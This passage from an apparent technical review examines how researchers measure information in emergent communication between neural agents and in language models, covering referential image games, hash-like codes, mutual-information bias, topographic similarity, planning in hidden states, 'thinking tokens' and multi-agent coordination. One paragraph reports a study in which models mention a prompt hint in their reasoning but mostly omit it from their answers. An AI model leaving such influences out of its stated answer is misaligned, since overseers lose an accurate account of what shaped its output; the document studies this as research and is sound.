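Bouchacourt and Baroni demonstrated this in *How agents see things* (2018) with the game in which a sender uses one symbol to indicate which of two photographs is the target. The photographs showed two of 463 kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and the sender had 100 symbols. In the same-image game, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the different-image game, the receiver saw another beaver and another bayonet, so details of a particular picture did not help. They also tested the trained agents on pairs of random noise images. The table shows how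 often the receiver chose correctly (chance is 50%).

| Trained on | Tested on same images | Tested on different images | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on photographs communicated nearly as well about noise, which contains no objects. Those trained on different images did slightly better on noise than on the game they had learned.

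The agents' internal states supported the same conclusion. Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender's activations and in the receiver's, then rank-correlated the two lists. In successful runs of the same-image game, the correlation was 0.98. Each agent's correlation with the pretrained image network that supplied its inputs was only 0.33, although such networks represent object categories well. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender. The agents' internal states had become similar to each other but had lost much of the information about which photographs show the same kind of thing.

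With only two candidate pictures, the sender can identify the target by signaling whether it has more or less of some quantity than the other picture. This works for noise as well as for pictures of beavers. Consistent with this explanation, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of noise pairs when the researchers switched which picture was the target.

The different-image game suggests that Bouchacourt and Baroni go too far in concluding that the agents had extracted no concept-level information. A receiver that is right 83% of the time in a two-way choice must get at least 0.34 bits from the message, and here that information had to be about something that different photographs of beavers have in common. The shared feature could still be a typical colour or texture rather than the concept of a beaver.

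### Hash codes and how to discourage them

Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, compare such messages to hash codes. A hash code is a short string calculated from a file to identify it, and similar files usually get unrelated codes. Two agents that calculate the same code from low-level features of a picture can win the game without recognising anything in it.

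Mihai and Hare measured this tendency in a game with 128 candidate pictures of ten kinds of object. They counted how many of the receiver's five top-ranked candidates showed the same kind of object as the target. Messages that named the kind of object would give a count of 5. They put the count for pure hashing at about 1, but about 1.4 is more accurate, because each of the other four places would hold the right kind of object one time in ten by chance. Agents with an image network trained from scratch scored 1.53, barely above 1.4, although the receiver found the target 89% of the time. With a pretrained image network, the count was 1.84.

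Making low-level codes less useful helped somewhat. Rotating the sender's picture at random raised the count to 1.60 for agents that learned from scratch and 2.07 for pretrained ones. Having an agent also guess the rotation raised the count to as much as 2.05 without pretraining, but the success rate fell to 69%. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Mihai and Hare (2021) later cropped, rotated and recoloured the two agents' pictures independently in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, and agents without pretraining then captured about as much object information as pretrained ones.

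*Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) combined altered pictures with the noise test. The receiver chose among 128 candidates, so chance accuracy was 0.8%.

| Training pictures | Image network | Photographs | Photographs of new categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical for both agents | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical for both agents | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
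| Altered independently | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered independently | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

The agents trained on identical pictures were more accurate on photographs. However, the noise test shows that they relied heavily on features unrelated to objects, and that altering the pictures removed this strategy.

Agents' failure on noise images is evidence that they communicate about concepts, but it is not proof. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) also found that its agents performed at chance on noise, and took this to suggest that they were not just communicating about low-level features. However, the pixels of a noise image are independent, so all noise images have almost the same average colour. Messages that encoded only background colour would therefore fail on noise too, but could still do well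 on photographs, where blue backgrounds often go with ships and green ones with deer.

### When colour predicts shape

A message about one attribute carries information about every attribute correlated with it. Suppose half of all objects are red and half are blue, 80% of the red ones are squares, and 80% of the blue ones are circles. One sender names only the colour, and another names only the shape. The table gives the mutual information in bits.

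| Variables compared | Sender that names colour | Sender that names shape |
|---|---|---|
| Message and shape | 0.278 | 1 |
| Message and shape, given colour | 0 | 0.722 |
| Message and shape, balanced test set | 0 | 1 |

The first row could mislead a researcher into thinking that the colour-naming sender also has a rough word for shape. The 0.278 bits are real, so a shuffle test can't rule them out. Conditioning on colour removes them, because this sender's message never changes among red objects. A test set with equal numbers of all four colour-shape combinations also removes them, because colour then doesn't predict shape.

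The two methods can give different results. A symbol that marks only whether an object follows the usual pattern has no mutual information with shape in either collection, but it has 0.722 bits of mutual information with shape given colour, because colour and symbol together determine the shape. A positive conditional value therefore doesn't mean that the message names the shape.

Both methods need more data. The two senders differ only on objects that break the pattern, and 400 rounds contain about 80 of them. If colour predicted shape 99% of the time, there would be about four. Conditioning also multiplies the first-order bias of the plug-in estimate, because each value of the third variable has its own table and each table adds the same amount. With eight states, eight symbols and eight colours, keeping the bias at 0.09 bits takes about 3,200 rounds instead of 400. Conditioning on five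 attributes with four values each would create 1,024 tables and require about 400,000 rounds.

A balanced test set avoids the extra tables, but someone has to find or make the rare objects. To find 100 of each combination, a researcher has to sample about 1,000 objects in the 80% example and about 20,000 in the 99% example. An agent may also respond unusually to combinations it rarely saw in training. If colour determines shape completely, no analysis of the recorded objects can separate the two, so the researcher has to create objects with the missing combinations.

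### Do inputs with the same message resemble each other?

Conditioning and balancing require a list of candidate attributes. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, propose a test that needs no list. A code is semantically consistent if two random inputs with the same message are, on average, closer together than two random inputs of any kind. In terms of variance, the condition is

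E[Var(X|M)] < Var(X),

where X is the input, M is the message, and the left side averages over messages. The difference between the two sides is how much the average input varies from message to message. The condition fails only if that average is the same for every message, so it is a very weak requirement, and the size of the difference is more informative than whether a code passes.

Ben Zion and colleagues use the definition to compare two games. In a reconstruction game, the receiver reconstructs the input from the message alone, and its loss is the squared distance from the original. The receiver minimizes this loss by producing the average of all inputs that share the message. The remaining loss is the variance among inputs that share a message, so the sender minimizes it by grouping nearby inputs, as in k-means clustering. They prove that if the receiver can compute any function and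 at least one consistent code is available, every optimal code is consistent.

In a discrimination game, the receiver picks the target from several candidates. Its best strategy is to rule out every candidate for which the sender would have sent a different message and guess among the rest. The success rate therefore depends only on how often the sender uses each message. Suppose there are eight equally common objects and four messages, each covering two objects. If the receiver chooses between the target and one other object drawn at random, the two share a message a quarter of the time, and the receiver's success rate is 87.5%. This is the best possible result with four messages, whether the code groups cats with dogs or cats with trucks.

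The theorem shows that an arbitrary grouping can be optimal, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore trained agents on images of simple shapes and handwritten digits. In a finite sample, even a random code reduces the variance within messages, and a message that occurs only once has no variance. They corrected for this by randomly reassigning images to messages while keeping the number of images per message the same.

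| Images and game | Different messages | Accuracy with 41 candidates | Variance within messages | Variance after random reassignment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 31.6% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes, discrimination | 252 | 62.0% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| Digits, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88.0% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| Digits, discrimination | 402 | 78.8% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |

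The reconstruction codes were more consistent than the discrimination codes on both sets of images. On the shapes they were also much worse at picking out the target, so success at that task is a poor guide to consistency. The discrimination codes were still more consistent than random reassignment, which the theorem does not require, possibly because networks tend to give similar inputs similar messages even before training. A comparison with untrained senders would test this explanation.

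The definition also assumes that distance between inputs reflects difference in meaning. Pixel distance often doesn't, since a white cat on a dark sofa may be closer to a white cup on a dark table than to a black cat. For the digits, Ben Zion and colleagues could check this with labels. Nearly all images that shared a message in the reconstruction game showed the same digit, while messages from the discrimination game mixed digits much more. The assumption is harder to defend for photographs, and the researchers suggest measuring distance between the images' activations in a pretrained network instead.

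### Synonyms and homonyms

Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between distances among inputs and distances among messages. It compares all pairs of inputs, not just those with the same message, so it is lower when a code gives similar inputs dissimilar messages. On the digit images it was 0.37 for reconstruction and 0.36 for discrimination, although the two codes clearly differed in consistency.

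Synonyms, different forms with the same meaning, can hide a regular code. Suppose the first symbol of a message gives the shape, with "a" or "c" for a square and "b" or "d" for a circle. The second gives the colour, with "a" or "c" for red and "b" or "d" for green. The sender might then describe a red square as "aa", a red circle as "bc", a green square as "cb" and a green circle as "dd". Every pair of messages differs in both positions, so the distances between messages are all equal and their correlation with distances between meanings cannot be computed. A listener who knows the four rules can still read every message.

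Homonyms, forms with several meanings, cause the opposite error by making the messages for different things look alike. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that both synonyms and homonyms are compatible with regular rules, because a synonym can still combine with the rest of the message and context can resolve a homonym. It measures synonymy as the entropy of the symbol in a given position for each attribute value, divided by the maximum possible. In the example this is 1 bit out of 2, or 0.5. Homonymy is the corresponding entropy of attribute values for each symbol. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports both, along with topographic similarity and a measure of how freely the order of symbols varies. These measures assume that each attribute has something like its own symbol and position. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*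 (2025) argues that this is too narrow when possible messages far outnumber the things to describe.

The choice of measure has affected conclusions about whether regular codes help agents describe new objects. An influential 2020 experiment found no correlation between topographic similarity and success on new objects. According to Galke and Raviv's 2024 review, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, Conklin and Smith reanalyzed this result and concluded that the correlation was missing because topographic similarity does not allow for variation such as synonyms.

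Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, offer another explanation. They split the agents' loss, like a probe's cross-entropy, into the uncertainty about the object that remains given the message and the gap between the actual listener's loss and that of the best possible listener. In a game with a million possible objects, of which the agents trained on 4,000, the remaining uncertainty quickly fell to about zero for both training objects and new ones. The messages therefore carried essentially all the information about new objects, but a fresh listener trained on the 4,000 recovered only 58% of the attributes of unfamiliar ones. When the researchers retrained the listener after each change to the speaker, stopping before it overfitted, the figure rose to 95% and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39. Mutual information was already close to its maximum, so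 measuring it could not have detected the improvement.

With a hundredth of the usual training photographs, the same method raised accuracy on new photographs from 39% to 69% for faces and from 51% to 64% for ImageNet objects, but gains in accuracy no longer went with gains in topographic similarity. A low topographic similarity score on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a code lacks general rules.

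### Translating codes and extracting rules

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the meanings of agents' messages directly. They trained a translation system on messages about photographs and a separate collection of English captions, without telling it which caption belonged to which message. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions of the same photograph. Translations of trained agents' messages scored between 6.1 and 9.2, and those of untrained agents' messages scored 0.07. On a measure of how well text fits the image, translations scored at most 0.19 for trained agents and 0.15 for untrained agents, while real captions scored 0.29. Some translations mentioned objects that were not in the picture, such as a computer mouse.

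Untrained agents are a useful null but an easily beaten one. Their messages were much more varied than the trained agents', so the system may have failed to produce fluent captions from them. A system that wrote plausible captions without using the messages would score higher than that, since many photographs show a man, a table or a street. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different photograph would keep the fluency but remove the connection to the photograph's content. The drop in score would measure how much the translation reflects the message.

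Extracting rules raises the same problem. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) groups messages by an attribute of the image and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It discards positions that have the same symbol in all messages and reports the rest as rules. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, the method found 12 to 25 rules for each speaker, although topographic similarity was close to zero.

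Vanderplaetse and colleagues do not compare these counts with shuffled or random messages, so we can't tell how many of the rules arose by chance. The method keeps a position even if one symbol fills it in 99% of all messages, and a random group of 25 images will then have the same symbol there 78% of the time. Shuffling the attributes among the images and rerunning the method would show how many rules to expect by chance. The method also sometimes cannot assign a value when attributes largely determine each other. Shuffling would not fix this, because the correlation between the attributes is real.

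*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding morphemes, the smallest parts of a message that have a meaning. The algorithm calculates the mutual information between the presence of each string of symbols and the presence of each meaning, records the pair with the highest value, deletes that pair wherever it occurs, and repeats. In one code, it matched the symbol 32 with "circle" and the sequence 3, 6 with "not gray". It recovered morphemes much better than standard word-alignment methods did in tests on artificial languages with known morphemes, including some languages that contained meaningless symbols.

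That is strong evidence that the algorithm finds morphemes where they exist. But it did worse on small collections of messages, where picking the highest of many estimates also tends to select chance pairings. The shuffle test for many layers and symbols, which uses the highest value from each shuffle, would guard against such pairings.

Another way to test a rule is to apply it to something new. *GlossoGen* (2026) did this with codes invented by language-model agents. One agent encoded new meanings and another decoded the results. The models could generally do both, which a memorised list of messages would not allow. But because these models were trained on English, they might decode some new forms by recognising abbreviated English words. Giving the same forms to a copy of the model with no exposure to the code would show how much of the success comes from rules the agents had developed.

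## What have these measurements shown in language models?

In a language model, the message may be a generated token, a written chain of reasoning, or whatever one model passes to another. The internal state often has thousands of coordinates. Studies since 2025 have found that these states carry information about what a model writes later. However, the best-known results don't rule out that the prompt alone explains the dependence between the states and the later text.

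### Temperature and the prompt

A language model computes the probabilities of its next token from its last hidden state. *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026) describes how an output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Each probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose a model has two equally common states and two tokens, and each state gives its own token a score of 2 and the other token a score of 0.

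| Temperature | Probability of the state's own token | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 0.87 bits |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 73.1% | 0.16 bits |

The states and scores are the same in every row, so a value in bits means little unless the researcher also reports the temperature.

Temperatures near zero raise another problem, because the prompt then determines every token and hidden state in the continuation. All the mutual information between tokens and states comes from differences between prompts, and conditioning on the prompt reduces it to zero. For example, a prompt about cooking leads to words about food and states that reflect cooking, so almost any summary of the text will share information with almost any summary of the states.

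### Why 50,000 tokens can amount to 100 observations

Suppose a researcher records 500 tokens from each of 100 texts and sorts both the tokens and the hidden states into eight classes, which gives 50,000 pairs. In an extreme case, each text has one token class and one state class throughout, and the two are unrelated across texts. Every text then contributes the same pair 500 times, so the plug-in estimate is the same as for 100 independent pairs, which averages 0.42 bits. The first-order bias formula with N = 50,000 predicts a bias of only 0.0007 bits. A test that shuffles the tokens freely also treats the 50,000 pairs as independent, so it would find a highly significant dependence even though the two are unrelated.

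Real texts are less uniform. If any two tokens from the same text are equally correlated, and likewise any two states, the number of independent pairs that would give the same bias is about

N / [1 + (m − 1) r_M r_S],

where m is the number of tokens per text, r_M is the correlation between two messages from the same text, and r_S is the correlation between two states. Suppose each token has a 50% chance of taking its text's favourite class and otherwise takes a random one, and the states behave in the same way. Both correlations are then 0.25, and the 50,000 pairs are worth about 1,550. Recording 5,000 tokens per text instead of 500 would raise this only to about 1,600, whereas doubling the number of texts would double it.

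Some variables have a single value for the whole text, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. For these, r_M is 1, and if r_S is still 0.25, the 50,000 pairs are equivalent to about 400 independent pairs. Sampling several continuations of the same prompt adds little information, because they all share the same answer.

### Do hidden states contain a plan?

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's processing of a prompt reveals about tokens it has yet to write. One variable was the activations at every prompt position in all layers but the last, a set that averaged 135,168 numbers in one task. The other was the final-layer state just before each generated token.

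They made both variables discrete with a vector-quantised autoencoder, which works as follows:

1. An encoder network compresses the activations into a short vector.
2. The program replaces this vector with the nearest one on a learned list. The position on the list is the code. In the tests of planning horizon, prompts had 256 possible codes and later states had 64.
3. A decoder network tries to rebuild the activations from the listed vector alone. Training reduces its error and also encourages the codes to differ from one another and to be used about equally often.

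The researchers then counted pairs of codes and applied the plug-in formula, usually with the first-order bias correction. They also tried Paninski's estimator and got essentially the same values. They describe their samples as very large but don't give the number. For a 256-by-64 table, the first-order bias is about 0.12 bits with 100,000 sequences and 0.012 bits with a million, out of a possible 6 bits. (Their appendix prints the bias with the wrong sign, so the correction as written would double it. The agreement between the estimators suggests that this made little difference.)

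The codes lose a lot of detail. In one task, the error in the rebuilt prompt activations was 75% as large as the activations. In tests on artificial pairs with known mutual information, however, the codes still ranked the pairs correctly for every list size. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare values only within a task, dividing each value by the largest in that task.

The results depended on the task. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's information about the model's state ten tokens ahead was about a fifth of its initial value. The information stayed high for later steps in a path-finding task, where the prompt listed the connections in a network and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. On short routes, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, and the researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

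A simpler explanation is that the code records part of the prompt. The second intermediate node on a short route is always listed next to the goal, node 2, so a code that recorded which labels appear beside the goal would carry information about that node even if the model had not planned a route. If the model always picks its top-scoring token, the complete prompt activations determine every later state, so the measured differences depend on which details the compression keeps.

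The same explanation could apply to their evidence that models consider alternatives. Each network contained two correct routes and at least one decoy that started at node 1 but never reached node 2. On short routes, the prompt's code had 7.6 times as much information about the unchosen correct route as about a decoy. On long routes, the ratio was 1.45. The decoy is a good control for whether a route appears in the prompt, since both kinds do, but only correct routes have a node listed beside the goal.

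Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not report results for shuffled codes or an untrained network. Shuffling the codes would show how much of a flat curve is bias. This matters because dividing by the largest value hides the absolute size of the estimates. Repeating the analysis with an untrained network, or with codes learned from the prompt text alone, would show how much of the apparent planning is already in the input. On ordinary web text, they found that the most recent 16 positions had the most information about the next token's state. This may reflect the text as much as the model, since nearby words predict each other.

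### "Thinking tokens" as information peaks

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the last-layer state at each step of a model's written reasoning with that for the correct answer. The researchers used 100 maths problems and six reasoning models, with about 510 tokens per problem, or roughly 51,000 positions for each model. Scores were low at most steps but peaked suddenly at a few. When the researchers converted the peak states into tokens, the most common included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which they call thinking tokens.

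The scores come from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) and are not mutual information in bits. HSIC uses two tables of similarities, one for each pair of states in a sample and one for each pair of answers. The score is high if observations with similar states also tend to have similar answers. A setting called the bandwidth determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar. HSIC with this kind of similarity, like mutual information, is zero only if the states and answers are independent. Rescaling the vectors changes HSIC but not mutual information.

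Qian and colleagues don't explain what they use as observations, so it is also unclear what the scores compare. HSIC needs many observations, but they plot a separate curve for each problem, and each problem supplies only one state and one answer at each step. If the program treats the coordinates of the two vectors as observations, the score measures whether the vectors have a similar pattern, not how much a state reveals about the answer across problems. The printed formula also cannot give more than 1, yet the average for one model is 4.0.

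The peaks themselves are weak evidence, because independent random numbers also produce them. A step counts as a peak if its score exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. Between 0.5% and 4.8% of steps were peaks, depending on the model. By the same rule, 0.35% of independent random numbers are peaks if they follow a normal distribution, and 4.8% are if they follow an exponential one.

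One control is to compare each reasoning step with the correct answer to a different problem. If "So" and "Wait" still produced peaks, the peaks would reflect something common to solutions in general. Qian and colleagues don't report this control. They did find weaker peaks in the models from which the reasoning models were trained, so training probably contributes to the peaks, but this doesn't show that the peaks reflect information about the answer.

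Their intervention is stronger evidence, but for a different claim, that thinking tokens are useful. Preventing the models from writing these tokens clearly lowered their accuracy on maths problems, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. The models evidently need these words or something like them, and one blocked from writing "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait". But thinking tokens are common words and most of the vocabulary is rare, so the comparison should block equally common words. Even then, it would measure how useful the words are, not how much information they carry about the answer.

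A follow-up paper, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026), shows how much the peaks depend on the bandwidth. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one peak for one 7-billion-parameter model.

| Bandwidth | Maths | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 89.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| 25 | 52.0% | 91.0% | 0% | 9.5% |
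| 50 | 62.5% | 94.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 100% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 200 | 94.0% | 100% | 60.5% | 88.0% |

In maths and code, peaks at the narrow bandwidths fell mostly on punctuation and spaces, while peaks at the wide bandwidths fell mostly on words such as "So" and "Let". Qian and colleagues searched bandwidths between 50 and 400 but don't state the criterion they used to choose one. The link between peaks and reflective words may therefore depend partly on that choice.

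Yauw and colleagues also generated three solutions to each maths problem. The peaks common to all three made up only 9% to 28% of all the peaks found, depending on the model. Their formula identifies peaks by position, and positions don't correspond between differently worded solutions, so some of this disagreement is expected.

### How much does written reasoning reveal?

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares written reasoning with a measure of internal effort, which counts a token as deep if the model's prediction settles only in its upper layers. For one model, longer reasoning correlated with lower accuracy on all four benchmarks (−0.63 to −0.95). The deep-token measure correlated positively with accuracy on three benchmarks (0.83 to 0.91) and negatively on the fourth (−0.66). Length is therefore a poor guide to useful computation, but these correlations don't measure how much the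 content of the text reveals about the hidden states.

Yauw and colleagues tested a more direct link and found that 63% to 94% of peak tokens were also deep. They conclude that tokens important for reasoning require more computation, but they also note that a large fraction of all tokens count as deep. If 80% of all tokens were deep, about 80% of randomly chosen tokens would be too. The peak tokens should therefore be compared with tokens at random positions in the same texts, preferably with the same words. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) controls for token identity by comparing hidden-state scores for identical tokens, mostly function words, in passages with different reasoning operations.

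*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' reasoning with their answers and does not examine hidden states. For 10,506 cases in which the prompt contained a hint, it records whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning and in its answer. The reasoning mentioned it in 87.8% of cases and the answer in 32.8%. A chi-square test gives a p-value below 10^−100, but the published counts give mutual information between the two of only 0.05 bits, out of 0.91 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer mentions the hint. This estimate pools different models and types of hint, which could itself create dependence. Shuffling only among cases with the same model and type of hint would test for that.

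### Coordination without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used shuffled data in a study of 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. A third of the groups got plain instructions, a third got a personality for each agent, and a third got personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

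One of Riedl's measures asks whether the group's error V predicts its next error better than the individual guesses X₁ to X₁₀ do:

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Another measure estimates synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide together but not separately. Riedl sorted each variable into two bins to keep the tables small. Even so, a pair of agents has four possible current states and four next states, so its table has 16 cells, and 15 rounds provide only 14 transitions. The first-order bias in the estimate of the pair's total predictive information is then 0.46 bits, when the most that information can be is 2 bits.

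To deal with this bias, Riedl smoothed the counts, tried the Miller–Madow correction, and compared each group with 200 shuffles of its guesses. One type swapped guesses among agents within a round. Another rearranged the rounds in blocks of two, keeping each round's guesses together.

On the first measure, 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl combined all the p-values by Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms, and got a pooled value below 10^−16. With 600 groups, a geometric mean p-value of about 0.25 is enough to produce that result, compared with 0.37 expected by chance. Pooling can reveal a weak effect present in many groups, but it also accumulates any small error in the null model that affects every group.

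Such an error is plausible here because all the agents get the same feedback. If ten agents ignore each other but all guess lower after "too high", the group's last error helps predict its next one. Shuffling blocks of rounds disrupts both this shared response and any coordination, so Riedl built a stricter baseline from simple agents that follow the feedback mechanically.

The choice of baseline reversed one result. With three bins and a linear time trend removed, synergy was significant for the plain and personality prompts but not for the prompt about other agents (p = 0.991). With the simple agents as the baseline, synergy was significant only for the prompt about other agents (p = 0.025), and it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three prompts. Riedl prefers the stricter baseline and attributes the earlier nonsignificant result to sparse data. That preference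 is reasonable, but the evidence that this prompt produces coordination beyond shared feedback is modest.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents these tests as a way to check whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. The link with performance is less clear, because the three prompts had similar success rates and synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, the information that agents share (p = 0.014).

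### Agents that exchange hidden vectors

Hidden vectors can carry more information between agents than text can. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each could hold 65,536 bits. *Beyond tokens* (2026) ranks three kinds of message by how much they contain. Key-value caches rank above hidden states because they also preserve access to earlier tokens, and token embeddings rank last because they include none of the sender's intermediate computation. *HyLaT* (2026) describes another kind, an average of token embeddings weighted by the sender's output probabilities, which avoids the noise of sampling a single token.

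These rankings concern capacity, and a receiver may be unable to use most of it. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aligns the sender's final-layer states with the receiver's input space using an orthogonal transformation, which preserves lengths and angles. The transformation is reversible, so the aligned and unaligned vectors have the same mutual information with the sender's state. We therefore cannot tell from mutual information which of them the receiver can use.

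A better test is to swap messages between questions, as Gazzaev and colleagues did with messages of four vectors. But a message from a random question usually differs in both topic and detail. Swapping messages between two questions on the same topic would show whether the receiver uses specific facts or only the topic.
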